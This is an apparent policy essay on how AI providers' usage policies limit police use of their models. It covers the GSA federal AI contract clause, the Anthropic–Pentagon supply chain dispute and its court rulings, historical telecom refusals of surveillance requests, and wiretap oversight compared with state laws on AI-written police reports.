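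Anthropic could reply that a single search of one phone for one case isn't tracking. That is probably what it intends, since it would be odd to allow police work in general but ban the most ordinary kind of detective work. But the uses that Cornelißen lists as expressly allowed include fraud checks that the account holder has agreed to, opt-in consumer apps, anonymised statistics, content moderation and journalism. None of them is a search under a warrant, so an integrator would be wise to get Anthropic's answer in writing.

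Anthropic's rules have been more consistent on ranking suspects, which no version would have allowed. But searching is hard to separate from ranking in practice. If a detective asks which of forty people in a case file had a motive, and the model answers with a shortlist of names, it has arguably recommended whom to investigate. A tool could avoid this by returning only passages from the file and leaving the detective to draw conclusions, but a busy detective will want the names.

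Title III limited what police could listen to and use, so telephone companies never had to set such limits themselves. A carrier that received an order had no say in what detectives did with the recordings.

### Whose terms prevail

When a police department and a provider disagree about what is allowed, the answer depends on their contracts. A department that buys directly from OpenAI accepts its terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that they normally override a conflicting customer agreement. However, when the November rules took effect, OpenAI confirmed that express permissions in existing agreements still applied, so a department that already had OpenAI's written consent for police work should not have lost it.

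Most departments buy from an integrator, whose contract may rely on an outdated version of the provider's policy. Thomson Reuters, which sells research tools to lawyers and government agencies, hosts a copy of Anthropic's 2023 policy among its third-party restrictions. Databricks, a data platform, hosts the October 2025 version of OpenAI's. A customer whose contract refers to one of these copies could still be bound by an older policy than the one on the provider's website. Anthropic's 2023 policy is much stricter on police use than its current one.

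OpenAI's approval rule, its main rule about police, covers the use of "OpenAI services". The rule may not apply to Draft One, the best-known police product built on OpenAI's models, because Draft One runs on Microsoft's hosted version of those models, under Microsoft's code of conduct. OpenAI and Microsoft could have agreed otherwise in their contract, which is not public in full.

In all these arrangements the company writes the terms and the police accept them. The federal government has begun to reverse that for its own purchases.

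### The federal clause

GSA, the federal purchasing agency, published a first draft of a standard AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) told contracting officers to put the clause into all contracts for AI capabilities. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* noted that the timing was pointed, since the draft came soon after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over "all lawful purposes".

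The first draft of GSA's AI contract clause would have given the government new rights to use the systems it bought, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Contractors objected strongly. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the concessions in the second draft, which GSA issued in June. They included a cap on what a contractor would pay if the government had to shut a system down, and protection for intellectual property the contractor already owned. The title also changed, from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding data within large language models. PSC (2026), a trade association of federal contractors, welcomed the second draft's narrower licence for the government but still found some of the duties on open-weight developers unworkable.

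GSA issued the final text of its AI acquisition policy at the end of September, and the policy took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. It covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, such as chatbots and AI document tools, but not AI that a contractor uses only internally.

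The clause's provision on precedence is the important one for usage policies. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, including terms that a user accepts with a click. It also applies to subcontractors that build or run a model handling government data. If the FBI bought an integrator's product through GSA, the company running the model would normally have to accept the clause too.

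The clause overrides a usage policy only where the two conflict, so federal agents cannot ignore every usage policy. Most of the clause is about protecting data. A rule that Claude may not recommend whom to arrest does not conflict with a duty to keep the FBI's prompts confidential. It would conflict with a term that let the government use the model for anything lawful, and the clause would then take precedence.

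It is unclear whether the final clause contains such a term. Will's account of the final text does not mention one, and the licence had already become narrower by June, so GSA may well have abandoned the idea. But GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the versions, and a licence can grant broad rights without using the words "all lawful uses". A provider that sells to federal police should read the licence before relying on its usage policy.

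Other parts of the clause could indirectly pressure a provider to loosen its limits. The government can suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed a performance problem. The contractor must also report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or degrades its performance. If a provider retrained its model to refuse more police requests, an agency could argue that the model's performance had degraded.

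The government also reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she did not know exactly what that meant and worried that officials could use it as a reason not to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the clause's general standard of accuracy and objectivity left officials a little room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor", though much less than earlier drafts had. An administration might use that room if it regarded a company's refusal to help with immigration raids as ideological.

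A company can avoid all of this by not selling to the federal government, an option telephone companies never had under CALEA. Refusing has its own drawbacks, as Anthropic found.

### Why the clause doesn't bind city police

GSA's regulations govern federal purchasing. According to Alston & Bird, the clause is meant for contracts that GSA sets up for use across the government, and PilieroMazza notes that the narrower June draft also applied only to GSA contracts. A city police department buys under state and local rules, so the clause does not override the terms the department has accepted from Axon or OpenAI.

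The clause might still reach a city through GSA's main catalogue of negotiated contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule. Federal law lets state and local agencies order some technology from the schedule, and GSA planned to add the clause to it in November. Such an order creates a separate contract between the city and the supplier, and GSA's standard terms carry most of the schedule's conditions into that contract. A police department that bought a chatbot this way could end up with the federal clause, which takes precedence over the supplier's policies, perhaps without city officials noticing. A court might have to decide whether a city's files count as "Government Data" under a clause written for federal agencies.

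Otherwise police must follow the provider's rules as they stand, and providers can change them quickly. OpenAI announced its approval rule for law enforcement 30 days before it took effect, and Anthropic gave 35 days' notice of its new policy. By contrast, carriers and the FBI argued for years about what CALEA required.

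## What happened to companies that refused the government

A usage policy protects nobody if the company drops it as soon as an agency objects. The better cases for judging whether a company can hold out are those in which it refused to give officials help that no law clearly required. The carriers that contested wiretap and pen register orders in the 1970s are less useful, because they were fighting court orders and gave in when judges ruled against them.

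### Qwest and the National Security Agency

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, asked large American telephone companies for their customers' call records without a court order. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had agreed, and that Qwest, the main local carrier in fourteen western states, had refused. BellSouth and Verizon denied the report, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that the two companies had taken part.

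The lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time, said that Nacchio asked whether the government had a warrant, learned that it had none and did not want to seek one, and told his staff to refuse the request. According to *USA Today*'s sources, Qwest suggested going to the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance, but the NSA declined because the court might not agree. The sources said the agency also hinted that Qwest might lose future classified work. Nacchio left in June 2002, and his successor ended the talks in late 2004.

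Nacchio claimed that Qwest had already lost valuable government work because it refused an NSA request. In 2007 a jury convicted him of insider trading for selling $52 million of Qwest shares in the spring of 2001, when he knew the company would probably miss its financial targets. His defence was that he had been optimistic because he expected secret government contracts. In court papers unsealed that October, he described a visit to NSA headquarters on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks, to discuss a computer contract worth about $2 billion. He said officials proposed something else, which he thought was illegal, and that the agency cut Qwest out of the work after he turned them down. The government blacked out so much of the papers that the public can't tell what the agency wanted.

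No court decided whether the NSA had retaliated. The trial judge excluded most of the classified evidence, and Nacchio's lawyers did not present this defence to the jury. The appeals judges who reviewed the issue agreed with the trial judge, reasoning that an executive who trades on secret bad news can't defend himself by citing secret good news. Nacchio went to prison in 2009.

His conviction doesn't disprove his claim about the contracts, but he had an obvious reason to make it. Qwest itself still won federal business in 2007, when GSA chose it, along with AT&T and Verizon, to provide telecommunications to the whole government.

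### AT&T's lawsuits and the immunity of 2008

The companies that helped also had legal problems. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants. The next month EFF sued AT&T. Its main witness was Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who described equipment in a San Francisco office that sent copies of internet traffic to a locked room.

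Other customers sued, and the federal courts sent about forty cases to one judge in San Francisco, Vaughn Walker. Federal law sets minimum damages of $1,000 for each customer whose records a company illegally discloses, so a carrier with tens of millions of customers could in theory have owed tens of billions of dollars. In July 2006 Walker refused to dismiss EFF's case, although the government argued that hearing it would expose state secrets.

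Congress ended the lawsuits with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008, which required a judge to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request describing the surveillance as lawful and authorised by the president. The Senate Intelligence Committee had found that companies received such letters regularly. All but one relied on the attorney general's judgement that the programme was legal, and the exception relied on that of the president's own lawyer. Judge Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in 2011.

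The Act also let the government order companies to help with surveillance of foreigners abroad, and take them to court if they refused. Yahoo had already challenged a similar power under a temporary law passed in 2007. It argued in secret that the orders were unconstitutional, and lost. The government threatened to seek fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo complied. The public learned of this only in 2014.

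Qwest could refuse because the government had not ordered it to help, but Yahoo could not, because by then a statute let the government compel it. Most of the pressure on Congress came from companies that had cooperated and wanted protection, much as New York Telephone had wanted a clear statute thirty years earlier. Refusals like Qwest's do not seem to have moved Congress, which removed most of the risk for companies that had helped and gave Qwest nothing for refusing.

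### Facial recognition in 2020

The clearest examples of companies refusing to sell to the police come from June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Within four days:

- IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software.
- Amazon banned police from using its facial recognition for a year.
- Microsoft announced its ban on selling the technology to American police departments.

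The government did not punish any of them, but a threat against Microsoft foreshadowed the events of 2026. Richard Grenell, who had recently been acting director of national intelligence, wrote that Microsoft should be barred from federal contracts for refusing to sell to the police, and President Trump reposted the message. Microsoft held a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion at the time.

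Microsoft's ban still stands, and Congress has not passed the national law the company said it was waiting for. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, but the ban covers only comparing faces in criminal investigations. In January 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use the same Amazon product, Rekognition, to search images for things like weapons and nudity. Amazon said this did not violate its ban. In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract for a British Home Office biometrics system that includes face matching for the police. IBM said the system did not use the general-purpose technology it had given up.

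Police went on using facial recognition. Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs collected on the internet, said in 2023 that American police had searched it nearly a million times. Older suppliers such as NEC and Idemia also stayed in the market. Amazon's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, stopped using the company's Rekognition software, but IBM had little of this business to lose, and Microsoft said it had never sold facial recognition to an American police department.

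Axon depends much more heavily on police customers. In 2019, on the advice of its ethics board, it decided not to put face matching on its body cameras. No government ordered it to reverse that decision, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people.

Overall, these cases support the prediction that police will buy what they need. The refusals lasted, at least in a narrow form, but police found other suppliers and legislators had no reason to act.

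### Anthropic and the federal police

The refusals that Albergotti reported in September 2025 were closer to police AI, because Anthropic was turning down contractors for federal law enforcement agencies. The only known consequence at the time was that officials complained to a reporter. The complaints did not end the deal that Anthropic and GSA had announced a month earlier to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government.

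Nobody has published the contractors' names, and we don't know what they did next. They may have used another company's model, dropped the project, or found that a person could do the work. No state or local police department appears to have penalised an AI provider for refusing it.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is much better documented because it went to court. By January 2026 the company gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had accepted these terms, given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed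 an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new AI platform for the whole department. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own.

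Officials also worried about having to ask a supplier for permission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it. The Pentagon did not want to depend on a supplier during a war the way police depend on a carrier, whose own staff must activate a wiretap.

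On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that his other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

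Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

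The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Border Patrol, ordered firewall blocks to keep all its staff from using it. So some federal police lost access to Claude because of the president's order, not because they had their own dispute with Anthropic.

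Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic could also have affected police products. An integrator such as Palantir, which sells to both the military and immigration agencies, would have had to choose between its Pentagon contracts and Claude, and the contracts would almost certainly have mattered more.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to another company's model. In a lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen. The measures were never fully in force for long, because Lin suspended most of them on 26 March.

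Some officials were still trying to make a deal. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to news reports, the NSA and NASA had begun using it.

### What the rivals accepted

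xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses term before the deadline. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's quick agreement were "safety theater". After public criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement, and it added wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans.

Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil in December 2025. In April 2026, *The Information* reported that Google had also agreed to classified use for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly stated that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations and required the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asked.

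By spring the Pentagon therefore had at least three other suppliers. OpenAI and Google announced limits on the same two subjects as Anthropic, but the limits differed in who would decide when the government had crossed them. If other companies had also refused a contract that gave them no veto, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice, but each of them could win the business by accepting.

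### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court | Federal appeals court |
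| Decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Lin found several signs of retaliation. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The private negotiations had been polite, and officials mentioned the designation only after the dispute reached the press. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his four-page justification. The government also gave up much of its technical case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that the company can't reach a model once it is running on military systems.

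Lin struck down both the designation and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's technology during a war. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" beyond the two the company had already set.

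In September the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The main legal question was whether a company has to intend harm. The 2018 Act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that somebody will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system in order to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress was thinking of hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains that the majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" neutral dictionary meanings. On that reading, a company can "manipulate" a system by controlling it skilfully and "deny" its use by declining to allow something,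 whatever its reasons.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the Act was aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. That would describe any AI provider that takes its usage policy seriously. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also thinks that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

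Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

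The outcome matters to police because heads of civilian agencies can use the 2018 Act, as the military can. City police departments cannot. If the ruling stands, the Justice Department or Homeland Security could try to exclude a provider whose limits obstructed their investigators. They would still have to show a risk to national security, and courts might defer to them less than to the Pentagon in wartime.

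### What made refusal cheap or expensive

Police could easily replace Amazon's facial recognition, so the company's refusal had little effect and nobody had much reason to punish it. Claude was harder to replace, at least at first, because few leading models were running on classified networks when the dispute began. That gave Anthropic's refusal more force and the Pentagon more reason to retaliate. The difficulty of replacing Claude probably also explains why agencies kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos after the president had told them to stop using its products. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a provider whose model is much better than its rivals' can expect both more influence and more retaliation.

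Anthropic could have borne the loss of its Pentagon contract, which was worth $200 million over two years, a small fraction of the billions the company said it stood to lose. The larger threat was losing other customers, who feared for their own government business. Police departments cannot threaten a provider in this way. They can stop buying, but their budgets are too small for that to hurt much. A state government could do more by refusing to contract with any company that uses a particular model, though none seems to have tried it.

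Public opinion helped the companies in 2020, when millions of people were protesting against the police. It also helped Anthropic, whose Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the weekend after the blacklisting. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic at the main stage of the appeal and one for the government. Those supporting Anthropic included 149 former judges, former military service secretaries, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic still lost, and a provider that refuses the police may not even have public support. After the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, people were angry with OpenAI for telling the police too little.

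Courts protected Anthropic from punishment more effectively than they protected Qwest, mainly because officials had announced their motives on social media. Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said the NSA had withheld a contract from the company, but the evidence was classified. A police department that resents a provider's limits is more likely to behave as he said the NSA did. It can let a contract expire, or write its next request for bids around a competitor's product, without giving a reason. The provider would have little evidence to show a judge, and it might have no case, because governments are generally free to choose their suppliers.

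## Checks on wiretaps and checks on police use of AI

Federal law regulates a wiretap from the application to the trial, but much less law applies when police use AI on evidence they already hold. Officials who object to AI companies' limits argue that the law restrains police enough, so a supplier should not add rules of its own. That argument is strong for wiretaps, but permission to do anything lawful gives police much more latitude when they use AI on such evidence.

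### What the law controls in a wiretap

The U.S. Code lets police apply for a wiretap without knowing the target's name. But in 1977 the Supreme Court held that an application must name everyone whom the government has probable cause to suspect and expects to overhear, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Surveillance Title III Applications*.

Under the duty to try other methods first, agents have to tell the judge how the investigation is going and why ordinary methods would be difficult. The duty does not make wiretaps a last resort, according to a 2018 federal appeals court ruling quoted by the legal research site Alexi.

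While the tap runs, police must keep the interception of irrelevant calls to a minimum. Typically an officer listens to the start of a call, switches off if it has nothing to do with the crime, and checks back from time to time. When the order expires, police give the recordings to the judge, who seals them, and they must be kept for at least ten years. Within ninety days of the tap's end, the judge must notify the people named in the order, even if they were never charged, although prosecutors can ask for a delay.

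In an emergency, such as an immediate danger to someone's life, specially designated officers may start a tap without an order. They must apply for one within 48 hours, and if the judge refuses, the law treats what they recorded as illegally obtained.

The U.S. Code's *Prohibition of use as evidence of intercepted wire or oral communications* keeps illegally intercepted calls out of trials, along with anything police learned from them. Congress did not extend this rule to electronic messages when it brought them under Title III in 1986. To keep illegally intercepted text messages out of a trial, a defendant must usually show that police also violated the Constitution. The same would apply to messages typed to a chatbot.

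The U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity*, part of CALEA, requires a carrier's own employee to start each tap. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintaining secure and accurate records* also requires the carrier to record every interception, including any that lacked proper authorisation. The record must show the telephone number, the start time and the officer who presented the authorisation, according to the FCC's *Maintaining secure and accurate records* (2016). An investigator could therefore compare the carrier's record of a tap with the police account.

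### What the annual counts show

Judges and prosecutors must report wiretaps to the federal courts' administrative office, which sends Congress a public count by 30 June each year. According to the U.S. Courts, federal judges authorised 873 wiretaps in 2025 and state judges authorised 862. The total of 1,735 was 24 percent lower than in 2024 and 58 percent lower than the 4,148 in 2015.

The office also publishes some of the agencies' explanations. The Drug Enforcement Administration's wiretaps fell from 1,157 to 416, and the agency said it had cleared a backlog of old cases in 2024. Officials encountered encryption in 525 of the 2025 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of them. By the end of the year, the wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions.

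The count is incomplete. For 329 of the 2025 wiretaps, the office had a judge's report but no data from prosecutors, some of whom may have withheld it to protect a continuing investigation. According to a U.S. Courts summary, nobody has to report a tap to which one of the callers consented, or most uses of a pen register. Judges can also extend taps past the thirty-day limit. They granted 1,242 extensions, and one tap in a California drug case ran for 330 days.

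The Washington Times (2016) reported that judges refused none of the 4,148 wiretap requests made in 2015. It is hard to tell from this how carefully judges check applications. They may approve whatever prosecutors submit, or prosecutors may submit only strong applications because each one takes so much work.

Some wiretaps now collect more messages than people can read. In Hampden, Massachusetts, police intercepted 315,815 messages in 98 days of a drug investigation, or more than 3,200 a day. AI could sort them, but the duty to minimise the interception of irrelevant communications was written for an officer who can stop listening. Software has to process every message before it can discard the irrelevant ones, and the statute does not address whether that is acceptable.

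### The FBI's exigent letters

For more than three years, the FBI broke a clear law on telephone records of who called whom, and no one outside the bureau stopped it. In national security investigations, the FBI can demand these records with a national security letter, which a senior FBI official signs and no judge reviews.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a telephone company placed one of its fraud analysts in the FBI's New York office to help trace the hijackers' calls. Agents there began taking phone records immediately and promising a subpoena later. Glenn Fine, then the Justice Department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside the department, told a House subcommittee how the practice spread (*Statement of Glenn A. Fine*, 2010).

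Between March 2003 and November 2006, a unit at FBI headquarters sent three telephone companies at least 722 "exigent letters", asking for records on more than 2,000 numbers. In most of the letters, the unit mentioned an emergency and stated that subpoenas were already with prosecutors. Often there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena.

Employees of the three companies worked inside the unit and could search their companies' databases from there. One senior official told investigators this arrangement was "like having the ATM in your living room." The employees sometimes wrote the letters for agents to sign. Agents also asked for records on at least 3,500 numbers by email, telephone or post-it note, or in person. In what the unit called "sneak peeks", company staff described what the records contained or let agents look at the screen.

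The requests often gave no dates, so the FBI received far more records than it would have with proper letters. In two leak investigations, it obtained reporters' calling records without the attorney general's approval, and one set stayed in a database for more than three years. FBI lawyers learned of the exigent letters in late 2004 and did not stop them. In 2006, after the inspector general started asking questions, the FBI issued 11 improper "blanket" letters to cover requests it had already made. It ended the practice after his first report, in March 2007, and later deleted records for nearly 20 percent of the phone numbers it reviewed.

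The case is evidence against treating the law as a sufficient limit, because nobody enforced the law that bound everyone involved. It is also evidence against relying on companies as a check. Each of these searches needed a company employee, as each wiretap does under CALEA, but the employees served a paying customer that regarded them as part of the team. AT&T's Hemisphere analysts also worked inside law enforcement offices.

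The inspector general investigated only because Congress had ordered a review of national security letters, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010). He could read the FBI's files and question its staff, and he reported to Congress. Neither a telephone company nor an AI provider has those powers over a customer.

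### Laws on police use of AI

No federal statute governs American police use of general-purpose AI. According to *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026), a guide for police leaders, most federal proposals are voluntary guidelines, and the binding rules come from a few states.

California Penal Code section 13663, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires police reports written with AI to name each AI program used and to state that they were written "either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. The company that supplies the software may not sell the agency's data or use it for its own purposes, apart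 from tasks such as troubleshooting and improving accuracy.

The law covers only software that drafts reports from camera footage or an officer's dictation, so it does not require a detective who asks Longeye about a suspect's jail calls to keep the question or the answer, or to tell anyone about them. It also sets no penalty and does not require departments to report how often they use AI.

Utah acted earlier but required less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 2025, requires every police agency to have a policy on generative AI that lists the permitted tools and tasks. Reports written with AI must include a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have checked the text. Agencies do not have to keep the first draft. A later Utah bill would require agencies to publish their policies.

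Texas has a more general AI law, in force since January 2026. It bans government bodies from using AI for "social scoring" and, with some exceptions, from using biometric data to identify people without their consent. Felix and colleagues note that only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so someone police identify illegally can't sue under it. Colorado passed a broad law on automated decisions in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

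The European Union has rules for one kind of AI that are quite close to those for a wiretap. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from scanning faces in public places in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. For these purposes, a court or an independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance. Police must notify regulators, and the European Commission must publish yearly figures. The Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling, which OpenAI's rule resembles, took effect on the same date.

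The Act also classes some police tools as high-risk, including AI that evaluates how reliable evidence is or how likely someone is to reoffend. These tools must keep automatic logs, and police must assign trained people to oversee them. These requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's governments and Parliament agreed this year to delay them until 2 December 2027. A program that only drafts reports may not count as high-risk.

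### Draft One

Axon's Draft One is the best-known product that California's law covers, and the easiest to test against Axon's claims. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, has suggested that it could free up a quarter of an officer's time. Manchester, New Hampshire, dropped it after a study found no such saving. *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (Cushing, 2026) uses reporting by Forbes to explain why.

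Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, compared how long Manchester police officers with and without Draft One took from starting a report to filing it. Those who had the software spent a lot of time removing irrelevant details, correcting mistakes and adding facts it had missed. Most still believed that it had saved them time. This makes testimonials hard to trust, including one from a sergeant in Heber City, Utah, who says that AI report software saves him six to eight hours a week.

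In Heber City, the software picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background of a recording and reported that an officer had turned into a frog. An officer would catch that mistake at once, but could more easily miss a wrong name or a misheard word.

In Lafayette, Indiana, officers spent seven months testing a newer Axon product, Form One, which fills in the boxes on police forms. In emails obtained by Forbes, they complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when the footage was clear, and one said a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product. Cushing, a frequent critic of Axon, thinks a company whose software can't fill in a form is unlikely to summarise a police stop accurately, but that doesn't follow, because Form One is newer than Draft One and separate from it. The Manchester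 study is better evidence about Draft One, but it measured time, not how many errors remained after officers had signed.

Counting those errors requires comparing the draft with the signed report and the footage. In July 2025 an EFF investigation found that Draft One did not keep its drafts. The system logged that an officer had generated a draft, but the text disappeared after the officer copied it and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said the company designed it this way so that police and prosecutors would not have extra material they might have to disclose. Axon says that the officer is the author of the report and that the body camera video is still available to check it against.

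That defence works if someone watches the video. But if a signed report contains a false statement, the video can't show whether the software or the officer introduced it. An officer could blame the software under cross-examination, and a defence lawyer would have no draft to challenge that claim. California's rule solves this problem for departments in that state by requiring them to keep the first draft.

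Prosecutors can also refuse reports written with AI. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police not to submit them. Meanwhile, more departments are adopting software that writes them. News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026) found officers in several New Jersey towns using it to draft incident reports.

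In *Concerns about AI written police reports*, Ferguson argues that other states should copy Utah and California, but that this may not be enough unless courts and defence lawyers examine the technology critically. Defence lawyers can do that only if they know police are using it. While campaigning for the California law, EFF complained that watchdogs struggle to find out where police use AI.

### AI that police departments have not approved

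Some police use of AI never appears in a contract or a log. An officer can paste notes into a free chatbot on a personal phone and copy the answer into a report. Handlogten, a retired public safety lieutenant who writes a newsletter on AI in policing, looked for official guidance on this in November 2026 (*Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, 2026).

He found no rule in the FBI's security policy for criminal justice information. The policy covers data such as criminal histories and fingerprints, and sets the conditions for local police to use FBI databases. Version 6.1, dated 25 June 2026, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about detecting malware, and has nothing on generative AI or chatbots. The bulletin that California's Justice Department sent its agencies about the new version did not mention AI.

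The security policy's general rules on who may receive the data probably forbid an officer from pasting a criminal record into a public chatbot. But the policy never mentions chatbots, so an officer in a hurry is unlikely to work that out.

Two state police forces have written their own rules on AI. The Washington State Patrol bars unauthorised AI applications from its devices, and the Illinois State Police forbids its staff to enter criminal justice or personal information into any public AI system. Each rule applies only to the force's own employees. In New York, the attorney general's police misconduct office has recommended a law that would require agencies to list their AI tools, publish a policy and disclose AI use in reports. Most local departments have only the rules they write themselves.

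OpenAI's approval rule doesn't help much when an officer uses a personal account, because the company may not know that the user is a police officer. But the company may have the only record of what the officer asked.

### Who could notice misuse

| | Wiretap | Draft One in California | AI search of evidence police already hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each use | A judge | None | None beyond any warrant for the evidence |
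| Records that must exist | Sealed recordings and the carrier's log | First draft, user and footage | None, unless a contract or local policy requires them |
| Who else learns of it | Usually the people named in the order | Anyone who reads the report | Often nobody |
| Illegal use | Courts exclude calls | No penalty in the statute | No specific rule |
| Public count | Every year | None | None |

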